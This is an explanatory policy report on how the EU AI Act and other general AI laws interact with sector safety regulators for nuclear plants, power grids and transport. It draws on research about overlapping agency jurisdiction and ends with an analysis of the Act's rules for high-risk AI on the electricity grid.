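# General AI Laws and Sector Safety Regulators: Who Oversees AI in Nuclear Plants, Power Grids and Transport

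## General AI laws, safety regulators and how their powers meet

A general AI law is a statute that regulates artificial intelligence across the whole economy, an approach lawyers also call horizontal regulation. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. South Korea has had a general AI law in effect since January 2026. Sector regulators, each responsible for safety or reliability in one industry, have overseen nuclear plants, power grids, aircraft, railways and road vehicles for much longer. When a utility uses AI to control a pump, or a manufacturer builds an aircraft that lands with the help of machine learning, the AI law's enforcers and the sector regulator may both have jurisdiction over the software, or neither may.

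The question matters most for autonomous control systems, which are software that selects and carries out actions on physical equipment without a person approving each one. Much safety regulation relies on checking that person. For example, nuclear regulators examine reactor operators, and aviation regulators license pilots. Those exams and licenses don't cover software that takes over the operator's decisions, so some authority has to check the software another way.

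### What a general AI law regulates

A general AI law regulates AI according to the risk of each use. The same image-recognition model may carry hardly any duties when it arranges holiday photographs and heavy ones when it guides a surgical robot. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview of the law, divides AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems come next and carry the strictest duties short of a ban. They include software that sorts job applications and AI safety components in transport networks. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The remaining two levels carry light duties or none.

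The Commission says a separate law is needed because nobody can reliably find out why an AI system took a particular action, and older legislation does not deal with this well enough.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system will need a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, which is a check by the maker or an outside body that the product meets the legal requirements. After that, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces EU product rules, will be able to step in. These rules don't yet bind high-risk systems because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Most arguments about how the Act fits with sector law are therefore still about the legal text.

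### What a sector regulator does

A sector regulator's job is to control particular hazards, such as radiation releases or mid-air collisions, and its powers cover anything that affects them, whether a valve or a neural network. The usual powers are to license companies, approve designs, inspect sites, investigate incidents and shut down operations, though few regulators have all of them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the country and stations inspectors at the plants. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

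Grid regulators rely more on standards. After the August 2003 blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can fine companies that break them. Neither body certifies a utility's control software before the utility starts using it.

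The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft before airlines may fly it, and can ground it later. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The agency had certified the aircraft, including that software. Long experience with a hazard helps a regulator judge new software, but does not guarantee that it will catch a dangerous flaw.

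### Gap, overlap and duplication

Some of the vocabulary for describing responsibilities that agencies share comes from auditors. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a guide to the subject, *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*. The guide uses "overlap" for agencies with similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and "duplication" for agencies that provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. These definitions suit programmes that provide services, so they need a small adjustment to apply to regulators, which impose requirements.

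Overlap means that two or more authorities have power over the same system or activity, whether or not they do the same work. Duplication, one possible result of overlap, means that two authorities demand the same work or evidence for the same purpose. A gap is a risk or a piece of equipment that no authority effectively covers. An authority that has full legal power over a system but no staff who can examine it also leaves a gap.

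An AI system might open and close the spillway gates at a hydroelectric dam. The dam-safety regulator would want proof that the gates will open in a flood and that staff can work them by hand if the power fails. The authority that enforces a general AI law would ask whether the training data included floods as large as the valley can produce, and whether the system keeps a record of its decisions. Both authorities would have power over the same software, but the dam's owner would not have to do any of the work twice.

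If each authority also demands a study of what the system does when a water-level sensor fails, in its own format and from its own approved laboratory, the supplier has to duplicate work. There can also be a gap in oversight even where both authorities have jurisdiction. For example, the supplier might retrain the model every month, while the dam regulator approved the equipment only once, at installation, and the AI authority treats later versions as the operator's responsibility. In that case, nobody has checked the version that will be running when the flood comes.

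The number of authorities overseeing a system is therefore not very informative. If the AI authority no longer oversaw the dam, there would be no second sensor study, but also no question about floods in the training data.

### Five ways to arrange the two

Under the simplest arrangement, both laws apply. An EU electricity company that uses AI as a safety component in running its network answers to energy regulators under electricity law and, once the high-risk duties take effect, to an authority under the AI Act. The European Commission counts such components as high-risk in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt society. Medical devices are in a similar position. The law on them is listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, and the Act's duties apply directly alongside the product laws in that section.

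A legislature can instead make the general law give way wherever sector rules already protect people equally well. In South Korea, a company that has taken equivalent measures under another statute can count as having met the AI law's duty. The EU adopted its own version in July 2026, for Section A products only. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the operative wording. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties may be limited and for which systems, and the overall level of protection may not fall. In the EU, the Commission judges equivalence, and neither the sector regulator nor the manufacturer can declare it alone.

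Alternatively, the general law's requirements can be written into sector law, so that a company follows one rulebook and deals with the authority it already knows. Section B of Annex I does this, and EU aviation and machinery are the later cases. The instruction to the Commission varies in strength. It must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. For machinery, lawmakers told it to amend the sector law so that protection is consistent with the AI Act. The weakness of this approach is timing, because sector law stays the same until someone adds the requirements.

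The United States has no federal statute like the EU's and relies on sector law alone. Three cases illustrate this approach: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of its existing rules for AI, California's permits for driverless cars, and an older dispute over the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The older dispute did not involve AI, which makes it a useful example of a gap between two sector regulators in the absence of an AI law.

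Britain has taken a fifth approach, in which sector regulators keep all the binding powers and a central body advises and coordinates them. The United States does something partly similar by having sector agencies assess AI risks to infrastructure with central guidance. In February 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, warned that central principles like the American ones could lead to no binding regulation unless agencies were both funded and pressured to act on them.

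A single statute can combine several of these arrangements. The amended AI Act uses three, and which one applies to a system depends on the product it belongs to.

### The arguments for each side

In the early debate, commentators mostly recommended a mixture of general and specific rules. The Carnegie Endowment compared the draft AI Act with China's separate rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and concluded that neither approach was enough by itself, because a single law cannot set meaningful requirements for every application and many separate laws become messy for companies and regulators. Under the Biden administration, *Requisites for AI Accountability*, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), similarly recommended rules for each sector, with a shared capacity across sectors.

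By 2026 the argument in Brussels had intensified and was about particular products. On 26 March the European Parliament voted to move all of Section A into Section B, which would have put medical devices, toys and machinery under sector law. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry trade association, campaigned for the change. Its *Q&A* (2026) lists and answers opponents' objections, so the objections appear in the words of a group that rejects them.

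Defenders of the general law care first about consistency. By DIGITALEUROPE's account, the Commission argued that moving AI requirements into a dozen sector regimes would produce inconsistent standards and weaken its AI Office, which works across sectors. Defenders also worry about gaps in coverage. TÜV AI.Lab, a German venture of testing companies, found that 11 of the 12 sector laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. The Carnegie Endowment had argued in 2023 that a horizontal law makes gaps less likely where overstretched sector regulators lack the capacity to think about a new technology. Such a law also lets a government concentrate scarce expertise on problems that recur across sectors, such as robustness and transparency. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification firms, warned that moving the requirements into sector regimes would scatter the skills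 needed to assess AI. DIGITALEUROPE replied that these firms earn money from mandatory outside assessments. They do, but the count of 11 laws out of 12 can be checked against the text of the laws.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), written by European Trade Union Confederation officials in Social Europe, describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault. An ordinary machine-safety rule may require that the brakes work without requiring anyone to be able to work out why a model missed a person.

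A general AI law can cover more than lawmakers intend if it defines the regulated uses too broadly. In early 2024 *Critical Risks*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, examined US proposals to regulate AI in "critical infrastructure". It pointed out that the official American category spans 16 sectors and includes casinos, hotels and 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. A bill aimed at the power grid could therefore have reached most of the economy. The criticism concerns the American category, but any general law that attaches duties to a list of important uses has to limit what the list covers.

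Industry argues for sector law partly because the people who write the rules for industrial robots or heart monitors know how these products hurt people. DIGITALEUROPE expects their technical committees to fit general AI standards to the product better than a general committee could. Industry also points to existing regulatory powers, under which medical devices already undergo clinical evaluation, outside scrutiny and monitoring after sale. The association adds that nobody complains about AI in cars and aircraft escaping the AI Act's logic, though both have been in Section B from the start.

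Under the AI Act, a robot maker covered by Section A can follow the sector procedure with the AI requirements included, and one outside body can check both. DIGITALEUROPE therefore overstates the burden when it says that the maker must run two conformity assessments that cannot be merged, and it acknowledges the combined procedure later in the same document. Its better point is that combining the two sets of requirements does not remove the items they share. Assessment capacity is also short, as only about 20 of the 44 bodies that assess medical devices in the EU intend to seek approval to assess AI. After the final deal, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized machinery firm at up to €600,000 in the first year, though this is a lobby group's upper bound.

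Lawmakers did not quite settle whether the AI Act duplicates product law. In the preamble to the amendments, they wrote that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, because it deals with risks peculiar to AI. In the same preamble, they gave the Commission a power to limit the Act's duties to minimise duplication. These positions are consistent if the two laws mostly set different requirements but sometimes set the same ones, and finding the overlaps means comparing the laws requirement by requirement.

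The compromise of May 2026 moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. The union officials object that machinery has lost its AI-specific safeguards until the Commission writes new ones, which could take until August 2028. This objection is somewhat weaker under the amended calendar, because the AI Act's duties for AI in products now start on 2 August 2028, the day by which the new machinery requirements must also apply. Machinery would go without equivalent safeguards only if the Commission is late or carries over less than the AI Act contained.

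## What studies of agencies with shared jurisdiction have found

Comparing two statutes shows where their powers overlap, but whether the overlap leads to better scrutiny, duplicated work or a gap depends on how the authorities use those powers. Researchers have studied this mainly in the US federal government, where shared jurisdiction is normal. The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, an article on how agencies make policy together. This research is not about AI, so it applies only as far as an AI authority and a safety regulator behave like other pairs of agencies.

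### Redundancy as protection against error

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that giving two agencies the same task could reduce the risk of administrative failure. American scholars of public administration had for decades treated such overlap as waste. Landau took the idea from engineering, where a spare part can keep a machine working after the main part fails. Jason Marisam, in *Duplicative Delegations* (Administrative Law Review, 2011), explains it with a car's brakes. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten and their faults are unrelated, two circuits will fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. Later political scientists added that agencies with different expertise and legal duties approach a problem differently, which makes it more likely that at least one of them gets it right.

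This is an argument by analogy, without measurements of real agencies. It also requires the two reviewers to fail independently. Car makers can run two brake lines along separate routes, but two authorities that examine an AI controller may both rely on the supplier's test results or hire from the same small pool of specialists. If the supplier never tested the system with ice on a sensor, neither authority will learn about the problem from the supplier's file.

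Marisam accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it justifies much overlap. A second agency costs public money, adds to companies' compliance work and takes staff time from other work. He concludes that redundancy between agencies is justified mostly where a failure would be catastrophic or irreversible. For example, several US agencies gather intelligence on terrorism, and two departments must agree before some species lose their endangered status. A single organisation can sometimes provide redundancy more cheaply, as the Department of Energy does by keeping three nuclear weapons laboratories. By this standard, a second review is easier to justify for software that controls a reactor or a dam than for software that schedules a factory's deliveries.

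### Competition, and relying on the other agency

Another argument for overlap is that it makes agencies compete. In a 2006 article on overlapping and "underlapping" jurisdiction (meaning gaps), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that competing agencies can bring policy closer to what Congress wants than a single agency would. An agency that might lose its jurisdiction to a rival also has a reason to invest in expertise.

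Marisam questions whether officials and legislators behave as Gersen argues. Some officials would rather do a few traditional tasks well than take on risky new ones. Congress mostly notices visible failures and often responds by giving the failed agency more power, as when the House of Representatives proposed new powers for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after outbreaks of food poisoning. Marisam's objection is probably stronger for AI that controls safety equipment. Serious accidents in these industries are rare, so a legislature could wait many years to learn which authority had reviewed the software better.

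Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, examines these incentives with a game-theoretic model. A political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies choose their policies or how much effort to put in. Using several agencies can help the principal when their aims differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency has roughly the same aims as the principal, and it may be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. Several agencies can also do worse than one because of a collective action problem, in which each has a reason to do less if it benefits from the others' work.

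The same problem can arise among the people who supervise an agency. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each pay for an audit. Because one overseer's audit informs all of them, together they may carry out fewer audits than would serve their joint interest. Sharing information between authorities, though otherwise sensible, has this drawback. A grid regulator that will receive the AI authority's test report for free has less reason to pay for its own tests.

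A formal model of this problem cannot show how often real agencies behave as it predicts. Its assumptions fit AI oversight fairly well, though, because examining a control system takes scarce specialists and every authority benefits if another one finds the fault.

### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers, two authorities review the same AI systems that control pumps, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of the faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

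Now suppose that 30% of each authority's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a gap in the supplier's test data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause defeats several safeguards that were meant to be independent. The nuclear industry estimates its effect with the beta-factor formula. If p is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and β is the fraction of those misses that have a shared cause, the share that both miss is:

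βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, which make both reviewers miss the fault. The second covers cases in which both miss it for separate reasons. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the probability that both miss it is 0.03 + 0.0049, or about 3.5%.

If each authority also checks less carefully because the other one exists, and misses 20% of faults instead of 10%, the share of faults that both miss is about 8% (0.06 + 0.0196).

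| Illustrative situation | Faults that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who misses 10% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% | 1% |
| Two reviewers who each miss 10%, with 30% of misses from a shared cause | 3.5% |
| Two reviewers who each miss 20%, with 30% of misses from a shared cause | 8% |
| Three reviewers who each miss 10%, with 30% of misses from a shared cause | 3.0% |

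Adding a second independent reviewer lowers the share of missed faults by nine percentage points, compared with only two in the 8% case. If both reviewers became less careful and each missed about 24% of faults, together they would catch no more faults than one careful reviewer.

Adding a third authority hardly helps, because a shared cause makes all three miss the same faults. Making the two existing reviews more different would help more. If the second authority used its own test data, and this reduced shared causes from 30% of misses to 10%, the two together would miss only 1.8% of faults.

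The calculation also makes Marisam's point about cost more precise. If a system contains a fault, a second independent review pays for itself when the resulting accident would cost more than about 11 times as much as the review. The threshold rises to about 15 times if the two reviews can fail for shared reasons, and to about 50 times if both reviewers also become less careful. An accident at a nuclear plant or a large dam would easily exceed all three thresholds, while accidents in many industrial uses of AI would not.

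### What agencies usually do with shared powers

The calculation assumes that both authorities carry out a review, but Marisam found that often only one does. He studied what he calls duplicative delegations, statutes that one can reasonably read as giving the same power to different agencies. In his examples, the agencies mostly avoid duplication by abdicating, meaning that one gives up a power it could have claimed.

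In 1978 the Federal Railroad Administration dropped its proposed workplace safety standards after public comments persuaded it that the proposals duplicated standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It kept responsibility for the subjects it knew best, such as track beds and switches. In 1988 OSHA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which share jurisdiction over nuclear plants, agreed that the Commission would handle workplace risks connected with nuclear energy, such as radiation, and OSHA would handle the rest.

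Marisam suggests several reasons an agency might step back when another shares its jurisdiction. Officials may want to save money, stay on good terms with colleagues at other agencies, or avoid headlines about waste. Managers may also find it easier to run an agency that has a task of its own.

The nuclear agreement is workable in principle because radiation and falls from ladders are mostly separate hazards. An AI fault is harder to separate from the equipment it affects. If a model wrongly predicts that a pump is healthy, the danger depends on what the pump cools and whether a spare starts. If the AI authority oversees only the model and the nuclear regulator only the pump, each could believe that the other has covered the problem.

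An agency cannot always leave the work to another, because some laws require both to act. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture must both inspect certain food plants, so they have agreed to tell each other about unsanitary conditions. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must both review some pipeline projects. The Corps agreed to defer, as far as the law allows, to FERC's view of why a project is needed and what the alternatives are. This saves work but removes most of the protection a second opinion would provide on those points.

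Agencies do sometimes fight over a task. Marisam calls these conflicts blurred boundary disputes and finds that they tend to follow a new technology or the creation of a new agency. In one of his examples, companies applied to generate hydropower from ocean waves. FERC licensed hydropower, which was mostly inland, and the Department of the Interior handled energy projects at sea, so both agencies claimed the projects. The companies complained and senators held a hearing. A few weeks later, in April 2009, the agencies agreed that FERC would issue the licences while Interior leased the seabed and led the environmental reviews.

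The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had several such disputes in its first decade. One was with the Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, over radioactive emissions from nuclear facilities. The White House budget office brokered a deal that let the Commission set the limits. A public advocacy group sued to make the EPA regulate the emissions, because people saw it as the stricter agency. In 1976 the Supreme Court in effect upheld the deal. An authority set up under a general AI law is new and responsible for a new technology, so early disputes with sector regulators are likely.

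Marisam thinks these disputes rarely last long, because politicians and the White House dislike duplication. His evidence is a collection of cases, many of which ended in a published agreement or a court ruling, so it shows how agencies settle open conflicts better than it shows how often they leave something uncovered. In the wave-power case, companies that faced two regulators pressed the agencies to settle. A company that faces no regulator has little reason to complain, so this kind of pressure may do nothing to close gaps.

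Courts can sometimes close a gap in oversight. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's unused authority over seamen's working conditions did not prevent OSHA from regulating them. In an earlier case about a chemical that affected hospital workers, an appeals court ruled that OSHA could not avoid acting by pointing to the EPA, which had done little or nothing in that area. These rulings apply only in the United States, and they help only if some agency has the legal power to act.

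### Tools for coordination

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) are more optimistic about overlap than Marisam. They object to the word "redundancy" because agencies with similar powers often have different strengths. In competition law, for example, the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tends to seek orders about future conduct.

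They also doubt that merging agencies solves much. Congress rarely succeeds in doing it, and the conflicts may continue inside the new organisation. The Department of Homeland Security combined work from more than 40 agencies, but disputes over drug investigations persisted. In a reply to them, Biber (2012) called decision-making by several agencies a fundamental problem, since governments always have to choose how far to group different issues together.

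Freeman and Rossi recommend better coordination instead. One tool is a duty to consult, which varies greatly in strength. US pesticide law says the EPA "may consult" other agencies about an application to register a pesticide, which adds little because the EPA could do so anyway. But before the EPA issues pesticide regulations, it must ask the Agriculture and Health departments for their opinions. If they answer in writing within 30 days, the EPA must publish their comments and its response, which a court can later examine.

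FERC has a heavier duty when it licenses hydropower. It must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law, in which case it must publish its reasons. The strongest duty is to obtain the other agency's agreement, which gives that agency a veto. For example, the Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste unless the EPA agrees. A stronger duty makes the other agency's expertise harder to ignore, but also makes it easier for that agency to block a decision. An AI authority would probably have little influence over a safety regulator that can choose whether to consult it, and much more over one that has to answer its objections in public.

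The most common formal tool is the memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that divides tasks or sets procedures. Agencies usually sign these voluntarily, and courts generally cannot enforce them. These agreements can fail. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land, and in 2006 the department signed a memorandum with eight other agencies. Little changed, and developers still had to apply to one agency after another.

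A new agreement in 2009, which a White House council helped negotiate, named different lead agencies, set timelines and created a single record for each project. Freeman and Rossi conclude that reluctant agencies may need a central coordinator to make a memorandum work. Their article came out less than three years after the second agreement, so the case is better evidence of what went wrong with the first agreement than of what works.

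Agencies can also write a regulation together, which Freeman and Rossi call joint rulemaking. Their main example is the 2010 standards for new cars. The EPA regulated greenhouse gas emissions in grams per mile, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon. The two agencies used different computer models to estimate what new technology would cost. The highway agency could also let manufacturers pay fines instead of complying, which the EPA could not.

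Staff from both agencies formed joint technical teams and often met daily. They agreed on common test procedures and reporting requirements, and created a temporary alternative for small manufacturers that had relied on paying fines. The work also made each agency deal with the other's main concern. The highway agency had to consider climate change, and the EPA had to consider whether stricter standards would lead to lighter, less safe cars. The GAO concluded that each agency had contributed significantly to both sets of standards.

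This approach suits agencies with closely related missions that can both see a benefit in agreeing. The car rule also had the President's support, and without it the industry would have faced three sets of standards. But joint rules are rare, and made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010. The closest parallel in AI regulation is the EU's plan to fit AI requirements into machinery law, which will require experts in machine learning and machinery to agree on one text.

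The last tool is central control by the President, who can order agencies to work together, put a White House office in charge, or have officials review draft regulations for conflicts. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can settle legal disputes between executive agencies. The President has less power over independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and FERC. Central review also takes time, so the Clinton administration limited it to 90 days for a typical regulation.

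Freeman and Rossi base their conclusions on case studies and legal analysis. The article discloses that Freeman worked on several of the initiatives while serving in the White House in 2009 and 2010, so its favourable view of presidential coordination is partly an insider's. This conclusion is also harder to apply in Europe, because the European Commission has no power comparable to the president's over the national regulators that oversee railways or electricity networks.

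### Audits and statistics

The GAO's audits are more systematic. In 2010 Congress asked it to look for duplicative federal programmes, and it identified 34 areas to consider. Freeman and Rossi also describe its 2008 work on food safety, a field involving 15 agencies. The FDA sets standards for most foods, but the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed eggs. The GAO found inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and inefficient use of resources, and concluded that these added to the risks.

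Auditors can establish who is responsible for what and whether agencies are using an agreement they signed, but they can't easily tell how many contaminated eggs a single agency would have caught. An audit that Congress orders to find duplication is more likely to record the drawbacks of duplication than its benefits. For AI, audits are most useful for checking whether a regulator with power over AI systems has ever examined one.

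Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that when Congress reformed financial regulation, it concentrated on coordination between regulators and overlooked the option of more overlap, which might have stopped banks from choosing to answer only to the weakest regulator. A similar problem could arise with AI if a supplier can avoid the stricter authority by describing its product as ordinary automation. The supplier gains less from changing the label if both authorities have power over the product.

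In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues statistically analysed data on public-private partnerships in China, in which contractors work with government on public projects. They found that more redundancy was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors, though the relationship was not linear. This supports the industry complaint that overlap is expensive, but data on compliance costs cannot show whether the extra oversight prevented any failures. Complicated projects may also attract both more authorities and more paperwork, which would make overlap look more expensive than it is. An AI supplier dealing with two authorities is in a similar position to these contractors, but the size of the effect could be very different.

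### What to expect in the cases

If this research applies to AI, lasting duplication should be uncommon where authorities are free to divide the work, because one will usually leave it to the other. Duplication should be more common where a statute obliges both to act, as the EU AI Act does for some products. If two authorities demanded the same evidence for years without a legal duty to do so, that would count against Marisam's account.

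Gaps in oversight are likely to last longer than duplication, because companies complain about duplication but rarely about gaps. Gaps are likely to appear mostly where an old boundary between regulators divides equipment that new technology has connected. The dispute between two US regulators over the cybersecurity of nuclear plants is a test case that doesn't involve AI. If the regulators closed that gap quickly and without outside pressure, the prediction that gaps last longer is wrong.

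Agreements and central guidance will probably change little unless someone checks whether agencies follow them. The GAO's audit of how US sector agencies assess AI risks offers evidence on this. Merging regulators or appointing a lead regulator will probably reduce the number of offices a company deals with more reliably than it improves the quality of regulatory review. This is relevant to the recent British review of nuclear regulation.

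Finally, a second authority should find more faults if it uses different evidence from the first, so it is worth checking in each case whether the AI authority and the sector regulator run different tests or read the same supplier's file. If two authorities with the same file and test methods and similar staff still regularly caught each other's mistakes, shared causes of error would matter less than the calculation assumes.

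## The EU AI Act and AI that runs the electricity grid

On the electricity grid, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to AI systems that are safety components. Software that forecasts demand fairly clearly falls outside that category. Software that directly controls grid equipment is much harder to classify, although its mistakes could do the most damage.

### How the Act covers electricity

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk even when the software is not part of a regulated product. Point 2 covers safety components used in managing and operating the electricity supply, along with gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure.

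The Act requires the Commission to explain these categories with practical examples. The deadline was 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), a report from an association of privacy professionals. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The draft quotes the definition of a safety component as it stood before lawmakers amended it in July, so the final version will have to address the new wording. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice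 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under the Commission's draft, AI on the grid is high-risk only if its user is a company that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Member states had until July 2026 to identify these companies. The Commission bases this condition on the AI Act's use of the directive's definition of critical infrastructure. But that definition covers equipment and networks necessary for an essential service, whether or not the state has designated their owner, so the Commission's reading is narrower than the text.

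Under this reading, the same software could be high-risk at one distribution company but not at a neighbouring one. The supplier may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because they do not have to reveal their status. The European Commission says that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without saying why.

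That works for a single sale to a careful customer, but it does not deal with a fault that many small customers share. If 30 distribution companies without the designation all ran the same controller, one bad update could disturb all their networks at once, even though none is critical by itself.

The draft excludes AI safety components for nuclear energy production from point 2, which may still cover a nuclear plant's electrical equipment. AI inside a regulated product can also be high-risk through the product laws in Annex I.

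### What a high-risk system has to do

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the main technical requirements. The examples in the table illustrate these requirements for a controller that sets grid voltages.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for a voltage controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Work out what happens if a sensor fails or a power line disconnects |
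| 10 | Use relevant and representative data | Include storms and days of very high solar output in training and testing |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the model, its tests and their results |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Log the measurements received and the commands sent |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | List the grid conditions in which the model is unreliable |
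| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let control-room staff override or stop the model |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Return to conventional control if the model fails |

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name. A grid operator that builds its own controller is therefore a provider. One that buys a controller has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent staff to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

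Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks and degree of autonomy. It does not require a person to approve each command, so an autonomous grid controller that acts every few seconds could comply if staff understand its limits and can stop it.

The Act also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body. Classifying a voltage controller as high-risk would give the authorities much better documentation on it, but they would start with the supplier's own evidence, because no independent engineer would have to test the controller before it went live.

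Suppliers also have little technical guidance so far. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Companies that follow such standards can presume they meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

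The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the exemption covers every unit of a type and model whose first unit was on the market before the deadline. A supplier that installs one voltage controller in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. The preamble does not settle whether retraining a controller on new data changes its design. If retraining does not count as a design change, a controller could behave quite differently in 2032 and still be exempt.

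### Reporting incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happens. They have up to 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and two days after "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. They must report sooner if they have already established a likely link between the system and the incident.

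The word "irreversible" fits power cuts poorly, because operators usually restore power within hours or days. A regional blackout might therefore not trigger the two-day reporting deadline. It would still be reportable if it led to a death, serious injury or serious damage to property, but the longer deadlines would apply.

Grid operators also have faster reporting duties under other laws. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive on critical entities also requires a first report within 24 hours. One AI failure could therefore lead to reports under three laws, possibly to three authorities.

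Article 73 of the AI Act avoids some of this duplication. A provider of an Annex III system that already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law must report only breaches of fundamental rights to the AI authority. If NIS2 counts as equivalent, a grid operator that built its own controller might not have to tell the AI authority about a blackout the controller caused, while an outside supplier without equivalent duties would. The exemption reduces paperwork, but the AI authority could miss the failures it most needs to learn from unless other authorities pass the reports on.

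### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended definition in Article 3(14), a component qualifies as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose.

In July 2026 lawmakers added the explanation of purpose to the definition of a safety component and added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which matter for the grid. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used "solely" for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation and convenience. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so an optimiser can still be a safety component.

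The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) does not. If a faulty optimiser destroyed a transformer in an unstaffed substation without putting anyone at risk, the optimiser would meet the definition, but Article 6(1a) might exclude it and Article 6(1b) might not reverse that exclusion. A court could avoid this result by holding that software able to destroy a transformer is not used solely for non-safety purposes. That reading seems more sensible, since lawmakers kept property in the definition when they amended it.

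Recital 55, part of the original Act's preamble, describes safety components in infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A data centre can process data without a fire alarm. The description does not fit software that the grid needs in order to run. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they cannot justify departing from the law's provisions.

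In its draft chapter on infrastructure, the European Commission stays close to the recital. A system qualifies only if it performs one of six functions:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to neglect
- preventing physical harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- reducing the consequences of harm
- controlling or supervising another safety system

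The Commission excludes tools that only support, inform, organise or optimise, and tools used only for cybersecurity. It also asks companies to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. All six functions describe what a system is for, which leaves little room for the failure test.

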